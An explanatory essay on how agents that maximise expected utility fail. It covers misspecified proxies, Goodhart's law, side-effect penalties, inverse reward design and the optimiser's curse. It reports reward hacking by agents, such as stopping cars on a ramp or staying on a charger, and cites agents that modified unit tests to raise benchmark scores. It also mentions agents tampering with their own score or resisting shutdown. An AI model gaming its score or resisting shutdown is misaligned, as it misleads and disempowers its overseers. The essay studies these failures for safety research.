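# How agents that choose actions by predicted outcomes and a utility function can fail

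## How a planning agent chooses by predicted outcomes

A planning agent is a computer system that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. Its *world model*, which programmers can write by hand or fit to data, predicts what will follow from an action. Its *utility function* gives each predicted outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Its *planner* searches over the possible actions and returns the one whose predicted outcome scores highest. Engineers have controlled chemical plants in roughly this way since the 1970s. Chess and Go programs also work this way, as do some of the newest robot controllers. Philosophers and economists study the same scheme as a theory of rational choice.

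### One cycle of the procedure

The designers of an office-cleaning robot might want the floor clean and everything else left as people like it. Nobody has managed to write that down as a formula, so they score the robot on units of dust removed. What they want is the *true utility*, and the dust count is a *proxy*, the score the robot gets in its place. Some gap between the two is normal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions are rarely perfect, whether people write them or algorithms learn them.

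At the start of each cycle, the robot reads its sensors and updates its estimate of where it is and how dusty the floor is. The planner then proposes candidate plans, in this case a careful one and a fast one, and the world model forecasts the result of each. The careful plan is certain to remove 8 units of dust. The fast plan removes 10 units with probability 0.9 and only 4 with probability 0.1, perhaps because the brush sometimes clogs at speed. The utility function scores each outcome by the units of dust removed. For each plan, the planner multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results.

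| Plan | Predicted outcomes | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 units, probability 1 | 1 × 8 | 8 |
| Fast | 10 units, probability 0.9; 4 units, probability 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 | 9.4 |

The fast plan has the higher total, so the robot carries it out, and the cycle starts again. No single run will ever remove 9.4 units. The figure is an average over the ways the run might go, and this average is what *expected utility* means. In symbols, the agent picks

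$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where *a* ranges over the available actions, *o* over the possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability of an outcome given the action, and *U(o)* is its utility. The sum is the standard definition of expected utility, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, and "arg max" just means "the action for which this sum is largest".

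The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the designers rescore a clogged run at −12 instead of 4, the outcomes keep their ranking (10 units, then 8, then the clogged run), but the fast plan now averages 9 − 1.2 = 7.8, so the agent chooses the careful plan, which scores 8. Any score below −10 would have the same effect. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change any choice. Whoever writes a utility function therefore has to get the relative distances between outcomes right, which is much harder than ranking them.

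The meaning of "given the action" is also disputed. *P(o | a)* can measure either how strongly the action is evidence for the outcome or how likely the action is to cause it. These readings give different probabilities in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicted that you would decline a second, open box holding a thousand. Declining the open box is good evidence that the million is in the closed one, but doesn't cause it to be there. The readings agree for the cleaning robot, because its choice of plan neither affects whether the floor has the kind of dust that clogs a fast brush nor provides evidence about it.

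Maximising expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to an end, but it has critics. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rival theories, covers four problems with it: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, probabilities too vague to express as a single number, and aversion to risk. For example, a risk-averse building manager might prefer the certain 8 units and see nothing irrational in that.

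### Plans of many steps

Most tasks take more than one action, and early actions change what later ones can achieve. The usual approach is to assign each step a score, called a *reward*, and add up the rewards. (Control engineers tend to minimise costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) An "outcome" in the formula is then a whole sequence of events, and its utility is the total reward.

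A *policy* is a rule that maps situations to actions. Its value, as Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, define it in terms of costs, is the expected discounted total from a given state onwards. Written with rewards it reads

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

where *π* is the policy, *s* the starting state, and *γ* a discount factor, at most 1, that sets how much later rewards count. Say the robot can stay in its present room and remove 8 units in each of three steps, or spend the first step driving to a dirtier room and then remove 13 units in each of the next two. With *γ* = 0.9, staying is worth 8 + 7.2 + 6.48 = 21.68 and moving is worth 0 + 11.7 + 10.53 = 22.23, so the robot moves, although its first step earns nothing. With *γ* = 0.5 the totals are 14 and 9.75, and it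 stays.

The value of an action can be calculated as its immediate reward plus *γ* times the expected value of acting as well as possible from whatever state follows. Doing this exactly soon becomes unmanageable, since ten possible actions at each of six steps already make a million plans. Practical planners therefore look only a limited number of steps ahead, and they sample plans or search the promising ones.

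### Systems that have this shape

Model-predictive controllers are the oldest large family of agents that plan by predicting outcomes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) traces the method to chemical engineering in the 1970s and calls it one of the cornerstones of modern control. At each time step, the controller works out the best sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, carries out only the first, measures the new state and plans again. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) distinguishes predicted states from actual ones by writing *x* with the subscript *i|k* for the state predicted *i* steps ahead at time *k*. A cleaning robot with such a controller would plan a route across the whole room, drive one metre, look again and replan. Constant replanning limits the damage from a bad prediction, provided that the error shows up in the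 measurements.

Game programs search a tree of possible moves and replies, and early ones needed the rules of the game as their world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that instead learns its own model from play. The model takes an internal summary of the position and a hypothetical move, and predicts the immediate reward, a new internal summary, the moves worth trying next and the value of the resulting position. MuZero ran 800 simulations for each search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules.

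Robots can now plan with models learned from video. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common recipe, in which a planner samples many candidate action sequences, predicts where each leads, and carries out the best. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested this method on real robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The part of the model that predicts the results of actions learned from about 62 hours of robot-arm video and records of the arm's movements, without rewards or labels for success. The user supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner scores each plan by the distance between the predicted outcome and that picture, both in the model's internal encoding. For each action, the planner drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds of refinement (the cross-entropy method), which took 16 seconds, and the arm then made one move before replanning.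 With intermediate goal pictures to guide it, the arm picked up a cup and put it in place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%.

These planners reach distant goals less often than near ones. In tests by Couso Coddou and colleagues, agents planning over raw actions reached an average of 87% of goals 20 steps away and 42% of goals 80 steps away.

Few of these systems follow the formula exactly. The robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* predicts a single future for each plan, so it has no probabilities to weight. MuZero's model also predicts one next state per move, but its learned value for each position estimates expected future reward, so that value already averages over possible outcomes. All these systems compare predicted outcomes by score when they choose an action.

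### AIXI, the idealised limit

What would the procedure look like with no limit on computing power? Marcus Hutter's answer is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it by joining the theory of sequential decisions to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. In place of a single world model, AIXI has every environment that a computer program could produce, each with a weight. Simpler environments start with more weight, and every extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves it, so a 10-bit hypothesis starts out eight times as probable as a 13-bit one. Observations then shift the weights by the ordinary rules of probability. AIXI's policy is the one that maximises

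$$\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

where *ν* ranges over the environments, *w* is the weight of each and *V* the expected total reward that policy *π* would collect there.

This is the one-step formula, applied to uncertainty about the whole world instead of a brush. The agent needs no separate rule for exploration, because the sum already includes the later reward that comes from learning which environment is real. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent is optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher average reward under these starting weights. Other agents can do better in particular environments.

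No computer can run AIXI, because its exact weights are uncomputable. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes it as more a theory or definition than an algorithm. He also defined a version with bounds on time and program length, but known approximations of this kind remain impractical. AIXI is useful as an idealized example in arguments, and two of its features matter for the arguments about failure.

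Standard AIXI maximises a reward signal that arrives from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend the definition to utility functions over the agent's whole history of actions and observations, partly because maximising reward could arguably lead AIXI to seek power at its creators' expense. AIXI also treats itself as outside the world it predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that no event in the environment can change its policy. A cleaning robot built on that assumption could not properly predict what would happen if a technician rewrote its program.

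### Policies that training has shaped

Many AI systems do not run this cycle when they act. In the most common kind of reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in the situation and directly outputs an action. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. After training, the network can run without the reward. If an engineer deleted the scoring code from two finished cleaning robots, one running a trained policy and the other an explicit planner, the first would clean as before, but the second could no longer choose between plans.

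Alex Turner makes this point in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, where he writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Rewarding a network for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever routines recognise rubbish, seek it and put it away. Turner distinguishes this from teaching the network to judge how good it is to have all the rubbish put away. His account of the mechanism seems right. He also predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, but this does not follow from the mechanism alone.

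A perfect planner with a perfect model and a perfectly trained policy would both pick an action of the highest value in every state. Planners and policies differ most when something changes, such as the goal. The kind of robot planner described above can take a new goal picture and search for new actions without further training, whereas a policy can only do what its training has prepared it for. *V-JEPA 2* compared its planner with Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo placed the cup in 15% of trials and the box in 10%, far below the planner, but it came close at carrying a box towards a goal, succeeding in 70% of trials against the planner's 75%. Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, and the systems differed in training data and design, so the gap is not a clean measure of what planning adds.

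The line between agents that plan and agents that follow a learned policy is also not sharp. MuZero trains its policy network to imitate the results of its own search. When Schrittwieser and colleagues limited the search to a single simulation, so that the network alone picked the moves, it still played Atari games well. They took this as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. Extra search helped much more in Go than in Atari.

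Language-model agents are trained language models that act through tools over many steps. They start as policies rather than planners. Developers train the model to predict text and then tune it with reinforcement learning, and it produces each action as text. But a model that writes out its reasoning can list options and their likely results before it acts, and a developer can add an explicit search around it. LeCun (2026) therefore overstates the case in his lecture *World Models* when he describes such agents as pure action prediction, with no reasoning and no way to imagine the effects of their actions. He founded AMI Labs, a company that builds planners on world models. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far tuned models learn to make decisions implicitly, and how far the software around them supplies real planning. In such agents, a bad score does harm mainly during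 training, by teaching the model the wrong habits.

Each part of an explicit planner can fail in its own way. The utility function can leave out things people value. The search for the top score can favour plans whose high scores come from errors. The world model can be wrong in places that experience never corrects. Because the agent is part of the world it acts on, it can also score well by tampering with its own score or by resisting shutdown.

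## Utility functions that leave out or misweight what people value

The cleaning robot's utility function counts only dust. Suppose the fast plan also has a 1 in 10 chance of knocking over and breaking a vase. The world model may predict this correctly, but the utility function doesn't count broken vases, so the fast plan still scores 9.4 against the careful plan's 8, and the robot chooses it. If the designers score a broken vase at −20, the fast plan's score falls to 9.4 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.4, and the robot chooses the careful plan.

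Leaving the vase out has the same effect as valuing it at zero. Any figure below −14 makes the robot choose the careful plan, so the designers didn't need an exact one. But they did need to think of the vase, the cables, the plants and everything else a fast robot might hit.

### Omitted goods that compete for resources

Leaving something out of a utility function does no harm if the agent's actions never affect it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that under certain conditions an omission must do harm. In their model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and increasing any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that includes only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps increasing the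 proxy's value until it reaches, or gets arbitrarily close to, the maximum possible.

For example, the robot might have 10 units of battery charge to split between vacuuming (*x*) and filtering the air (*y*). The true utility is √x + √y, but the designers score only √x.

| *x* | *y* | Proxy, √x | True utility, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

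At first the proxy and the true utility rise together. Past the even split, each further unit of charge lowers the true utility because the loss in air quality outweighs the gain in clean floor, but the proxy keeps rising. An owner who watched only the first half would conclude that the proxy worked. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

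In the general model, if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Here that level is zero, so the damage stops at 3.16. The main theorem shows that, under two further conditions, the robot ends below any given level of utility, however low. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, as a bank balance can fall into debt.

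The theorem holds whatever search method the robot uses, but it depends on the robot increasing the proxy as far as it can. A robot that stopped at *x* = 5 would have benefited its owner. The model also excludes goods that help to produce each other, as clean floors might help to keep the air clean. Where increasing the proxy also increases an omitted good, leaving that good out does less harm.

### Wrong weights, wrong measures and too narrow a view

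A score can mention everything that matters and still be wrong. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distinguish three kinds of error, which they illustrate with a city that wants short commutes and low carbon emissions from its traffic:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy covers the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. The city penalises hard acceleration too lightly, and so emissions too.
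- **Ontological misspecification:** the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. The city measures congestion by average speed instead of average commute time.
- **Scope misspecification:** the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or period. The city monitors speeds only on highways, and congestion moves to local streets.

The categories partly overlap. Leaving out a good amounts to giving it zero weight, which could be classed as misweighting, but Pan and colleagues class a pandemic policy score that leaves out political costs as ontological.

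Even a small error in a utility function's weights can do serious harm. Marklund and colleagues proved this for a constructed case in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which can be adapted to the cleaning robot. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for each room it cleans, but a new room needs cleaning only once every 100 steps, so cleaning earns an average of 1 point per step. Because a charged robot cleans better, the designers add 5 points for every step it spends fully charged. The robot then scores highest by staying on the charger permanently.

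Pan and colleagues tested how the effects of such errors change as agents become more capable. They trained reinforcement-learning agents on nine faulty proxies, in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid, then graded them by a true reward they had never received. Making the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger tended to raise the proxy reward, but the true reward fell in five of the nine cases: one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the only scope error. In four of these five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly, along with a change in the agent's behaviour.

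In the clearest example, networks controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short commute, and the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Large networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which left the passengers there stuck but kept the average speed high because the more numerous highway cars could keep moving fast.

These networks were small by present standards, and the count of five failures depends on what the researchers chose to call the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk, which counts as a failure only because the true reward was the cost of treatment to a poorer patient. One of the four harmless cases was a Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement. It did no damage as networks grew, but longer training on such a proxy eventually lowered the true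 reward.

In most of the cases, agents exploited the difference between the proxy and the true reward even though the two were strongly and positively correlated. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), explains how this can happen. It builds on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues in which the correlation holds only for situations that some reference policy visits. In other situations the two rewards can differ without limit, and a strong optimiser may well reach those situations. Liu and colleagues therefore train an agent against the worst true reward that fits the known correlation. In effect, this subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and the penalty is weighted more heavily when the correlation is weaker. In five environments their method had better worst-case results than the earlier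 one, but it keeps the agent near what the reference policy already does.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive the minimum that designers would have to specify to make a fixed score safe for a very capable agent. They first compare two agents that know nothing of what people want. One is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The other is extremely capable and maximises an arbitrary score, so it may change the world beyond recognition. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of the outcomes these two agents produce.

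Their bound on the information that a safe score must carry about the true utility is a product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome. The second is one divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, and it appears because the score must also rank fallbacks in case the agent can't achieve its first choices. They suggest that for a coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and there might be millions or billions of fallbacks.

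The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, but someone who minds one broken vase will mind most broken vases. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with a shared value. They argue that the second factor stays enormous, but this assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A broad group such as "the floor is clean and nothing is broken" almost certainly contains something the robot can achieve, and then the second factor shrinks towards one. The theorem explains well how competence could turn a harmless gap into a disaster, but it is much weaker evidence that real scores carry too little information.

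### Penalties for side effects

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, requiring the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level solves the problem, because any increase in a suitably chosen proxy then increases true utility. But designers don't have a list of the omitted attributes, since they would have included those attributes in the proxy if they did. Side-effect penalties are meant to avoid the need for a list by lowering the agent's score for changing the world in general.

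Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, charge for lost possibilities. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus

$$\beta \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s';s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\right)$$

where *S* is the set of all states, *s_t* is the present state, *s′* is a baseline state used for comparison, *R(x; s)* measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, and *β* sets the size of the charge. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can reach a state and 0 if it can't. A broken vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. If those make up half of all states and *β* is 40, breaking the vase costs 0.5 × 40 = 20 points, and the robot chooses the careful plan although nobody mentioned vases.

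With *β* at 20, however, the fast plan averages 8.4 and wins again. The designers have to set *β* without knowing what they forgot. If they set it too high, the robot will refuse useful work that permanently changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

The choice of baseline can also create new misbehaviour. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes it should allow. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, such an agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. Another agent's baseline was the world as it would have been had the agent never acted. It took a vase off a conveyor belt, collected the reward for rescuing it, and put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the agent. Comparing each action with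 doing nothing for that one step avoids both problems, provided that the agent also forecasts delayed effects. This baseline still fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee on the seats adds no penalty.

Relative reachability requires a comparison between all pairs of states, which is out of the question in a real office. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced it with attainable utility preservation. Their agent keeps a set of auxiliary goals and pays for any change in how well it could pursue them:

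$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here *Q_i(s, a)* is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent scales this sum, multiplies it by a weight *λ*, and subtracts the result from its task reward.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a vase affects every goal that involves the vase, so the penalty reflects the loss even when the goals are arbitrary. In one grid world, five random goals were enough. A planner with a perfect model and this penalty passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, but a version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. In a follow-up paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found that using a single random goal prevented many side effects in larger simulated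 worlds.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that the original method offers no principled way to choose the weight *λ* and no guarantee about how often violations will occur. Its own method adjusts *λ* during operation to bound the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Whatever the weight, both penalties miss some harms because they measure only what the agent could still do, which doesn't change when, for example, a robot disturbs a meeting by vacuuming.

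### Treating the score as evidence

Designers write a score with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence of what they want elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method. If the designers tested the cleaning robot only in rooms without vases, valuing a broken vase at −20 or at zero would have produced the same behaviour in every test. Leaving vases out of the score therefore doesn't show that the designers consider them worthless.

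The robot assumes that the designers were more likely to write a given score the better its results in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\text{true utility of the behaviour that } \tilde{w} \text{ produces in training}\right]\right)$$

where *w̃* stands for the stated weights, *w\** for the true ones, and *β* now measures how good the designers are at writing scores. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate true utility function. If the robot simply maximised the average over the candidates, it would act as though it were certain of their mean, and its doubts would make no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it plan for the worst case among a sample of candidates.

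"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated landscape. The designer's training maps contained only dirt, grass and a target, while the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that followed the designer's score literally often drove through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even when the designer had given it no way to label lava. Both robots did worse when the score relied on a classifier that had never seen lava and sometimes mistook it for the target.

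Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution is indiscriminate, so the robot would avoid even an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also requires the true utility to be close to one of the candidates, which in their experiments were all weighted sums of features. A deeper weakness, according to Krakovna and colleagues, is that the method assumes the score is right for the training environment. If the test rooms did contain vases but the designers forgot to include them in the score, the robot would treat the omission as evidence that vases don't matter.

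### Repairing a score from feedback

People can also correct a score after seeing what it leads to. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regular updates to the score make the person steadily better off if the robot lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps a listed one, and if it changes the world no faster than the person can react. In the battery example, the owner would notice the stale air around *x* = 5 and rewrite the score.

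Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated the rewriting of the score. Their method trains an agent on the current score, then asks a person to choose the better recording in pairs that each contain one from this agent and one from a reference policy. A neural network learns from these choices a correction to add to the original score, and the cycle repeats. Where the original score already matches the person's ranking, the method aims to leave it unchanged. Where it doesn't, the method favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from scores that rate bad behaviour too highly.

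On the tests that Pan and colleagues devised, the method matched or beat the alternatives, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The experiments simulated the person with a formula that ranked recordings by the true reward, with some random error. Real people can correct only the harms they notice in a recording. The agent also has to behave badly before anyone can object, which is acceptable in a simulator but less acceptable where it can do real damage.

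### The objection from understanding intentions

All these remedies assume that an agent will follow a faulty score literally. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that advanced systems would. In a standard warning, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. It refused, replying that its aim would be "to eradicate suffering and save lives efficiently". Thorstad argues that a system that understands so much about people won't need its goals written as a crude formula and won't pursue a badly worded goal at all costs.

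He accepts that some misspecification will occur and go unnoticed. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. He mainly disputes the claim that such systems would seize power over humanity, which he says requires showing that the errors will be large. This is a fair demand, but a small error can have large effects, as it did for the robot on its charger, whose score contained only a small mistake.

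An explicit planner can understand what people want and still act against it, because that understanding is in its world model and its choices depend on its utility function. The cleaning robot could predict perfectly that its owners will be upset about the vase, and know that they never meant dust to matter more. The fast plan would still score 9.4, because the score has no term for upset owners. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build this separation into their model, where the robot has "no inherent connection to the human's utility function". Understanding affects the planner's choice only if its designers make the score depend on it, as inverse reward design tries to do.

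Language models don't have this clean separation. Training on human text and feedback shapes the same network that produces their actions, so what they have learned about intentions can guide those actions directly. Thorstad is right that Russell's story poorly describes how such a system handles a clumsy request. But training on a faulty score can instil bad habits that persist even in a model that explains human wishes very well. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognise a monstrous plan when someone described one and asked about it. The answer is weaker evidence of how the model would act during a long task in which nobody asks and a small shortcut raises the score. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of agents that modified unit tests, the checks on whether code works, to improve their benchmark results.

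## Why picking the highest score picks errors

Even a score that covers everything people value can mislead a planner, because the planner works from estimates. Suppose the cleaning robot compares three routes, each of which would remove 8 units of dust. Its estimate for each route has a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The planner picks the route with the highest estimate, which is usually one whose error happened to be positive. On average, the estimate for the chosen route is 8.85 units, although the robot removes only 8.

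### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The proof is short. Call the true values *μ* and the estimates *V*, let *c* be the option the planner chooses, and let *b* be the option that is really best. The planner chose *c*, so its estimate is at least as high as that of *b*. And *b* is really best, so the true value of *c* is no higher than that of *b*. Together these give

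$$V_c - \mu_c \;\geq\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The right-hand side is the error in one particular estimate, and that error averages zero. The left-hand side, the disappointment, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever the errors can change which option is chosen.

The size of the effect depends on how many options the planner compares. If *k* options are all truly worth 0 and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the chance that every estimate falls below *x* is Φ(*x*) to the power *k*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that one of them does. The average of the highest estimate is then

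$$\int x \, k \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{k-1} \, dx$$

where *φ* is the density of the normal distribution.

| Options compared | Average estimate of the winner (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

With 1,000 equally good routes, the cleaning robot would expect 11.2 units and get 8. Real planners compare a similar number of options. The robot-arm planner in *V-JEPA 2* drew 800 candidates in each round of its search. Similar plans tend to share their errors, though, so picking the best of 800 candidates inflates the predicted score less than it would if their errors were independent.

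Options also differ in true value, which weakens the curse because a clearly better option doesn't need luck to win. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. A fault in the simulation made their published figures wrong, and *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
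|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original article gave a disappointment of 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the correct figure. A planner facing that gap chooses correctly almost three times out of four but still overestimates its result by half a standard deviation.

A July 2026 post on a statistics blog, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that an agent can overestimate the option it picks and still have chosen well. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The only harm is that the robot removes less dust than its owner planned for.

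Picking the highest estimate can lead to a worse choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader commenting on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. The first is labeled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are very unreliable and range from 36 to 60. Anyone who takes the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

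### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with what the planner knew beforehand. Say that routes in this building remove *m* units on average, that their true values vary around *m* with standard deviation *τ*, and that an estimate has an error with standard deviation *σ*. If everything is normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives

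$$\text{corrected value} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V - m)$$

The fraction is close to 1 for a precise estimate, so the correction barely changes the estimate, and close to 0 for a noisy one, so the correction moves it most of the way to the average. With *m* = 8 and *τ* = 1, a familiar route with an estimate of 9 and an error of 0.5 gets a corrected value of 8.8. An untried route with an estimate of 10 and an error of 2 gets 8.4, so the robot takes the familiar route.

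If the assumptions hold, choosing by corrected values reduces the average disappointment to zero. Each corrected value is the average true value of all the routes that would have produced that estimate, so the chosen route's true value will, on average, match its corrected value.

If the assumptions are wrong, the curse comes back. Suppose the designers believe that the error on the untried route is also 0.5. The route's corrected value becomes 9.6, so the robot takes that route, but the average result is still 8.4. A wrong prior can also make the estimate too high. If untried routes really average 6 units instead of 8, this route's corrected value should be 6.8, so the planner's 8.4 is too high even though its assumption about the noise is correct.

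A large search makes these mistakes worse, because options whose noise the designers underestimated have their scores shrunk too little and so win more often than they should. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add that the calculation often takes too much computation to carry out, and that it can be trusted only if the prior allows for the way the world actually is. They doubt that any prior can account for the faults of proposals "highly optimized to look good to that specific prior".

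### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Random error is one of four reasons Demski and Garrabrant give for why a proxy stops tracking its target when an agent optimizes for it. Their list follows a classification that Garrabrant worked out with David Manheim.

The *regressional* mechanism is the optimiser's curse in another setting. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will probably get a better team than one who picks at random, but not as good a team as you would expect from the players' heights. This is because height is partly evidence of ability and partly noise, and choosing the tallest players selects for both.

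In the *causal* mechanism, the proxy is correlated with the target but does not cause it, so raising the proxy does not raise the target. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a language-model example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring system may learn to reward length, and a model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

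The *extremal* mechanism applies when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. For example, longer answers may have been better among those that people had rated, but none of those ran to ten pages. Gao and colleagues saw trained models write very long answers when a short one would have been better. The battery proxy failed in a similar way once the charge passed an even split.

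The *adversarial* mechanism needs another agent that manipulates the measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. The other agent doesn't have to exist beforehand. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a search through a large enough space of plans or programs will find some that themselves behave strategically.

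The mechanisms appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as the search gets stronger. A designer who tests a proxy with a weak search may therefore see outcomes only slightly worse than predicted, correct for this by shrinking the estimates, and learn nothing about what happens outside the tested range. The mechanisms also need different remedies. Shrinking corrects for noise, but it can't show that a proxy is correlated with the goal without causing it, as umbrellas are correlated with rain.

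### Heavy tails in the error or in the value

The proxy is *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true utility and *ξ* is the error. A plan with an enormous score must have an enormous true utility, an enormous error, or a good deal of both. Which of these happens, and so how much damage the error does as the planner selects harder, depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

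Extreme values become rare very quickly under a normal distribution. The chance of a value more than 10 standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 10²³. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding *x* might be 1/*x*³, which is 1 in 1,000 for *x* = 10. If true utility is normal and the error follows this power law, a plan that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary plan with a huge error. If true utility follows the power law and the error is normal, nearly all of that score is real value. If both are normal with the same spread, a score of 10 is most likely 5 of true utility and 5 of error, so harder selection keeps improving the outcome, but only half as fast as it raises the score.

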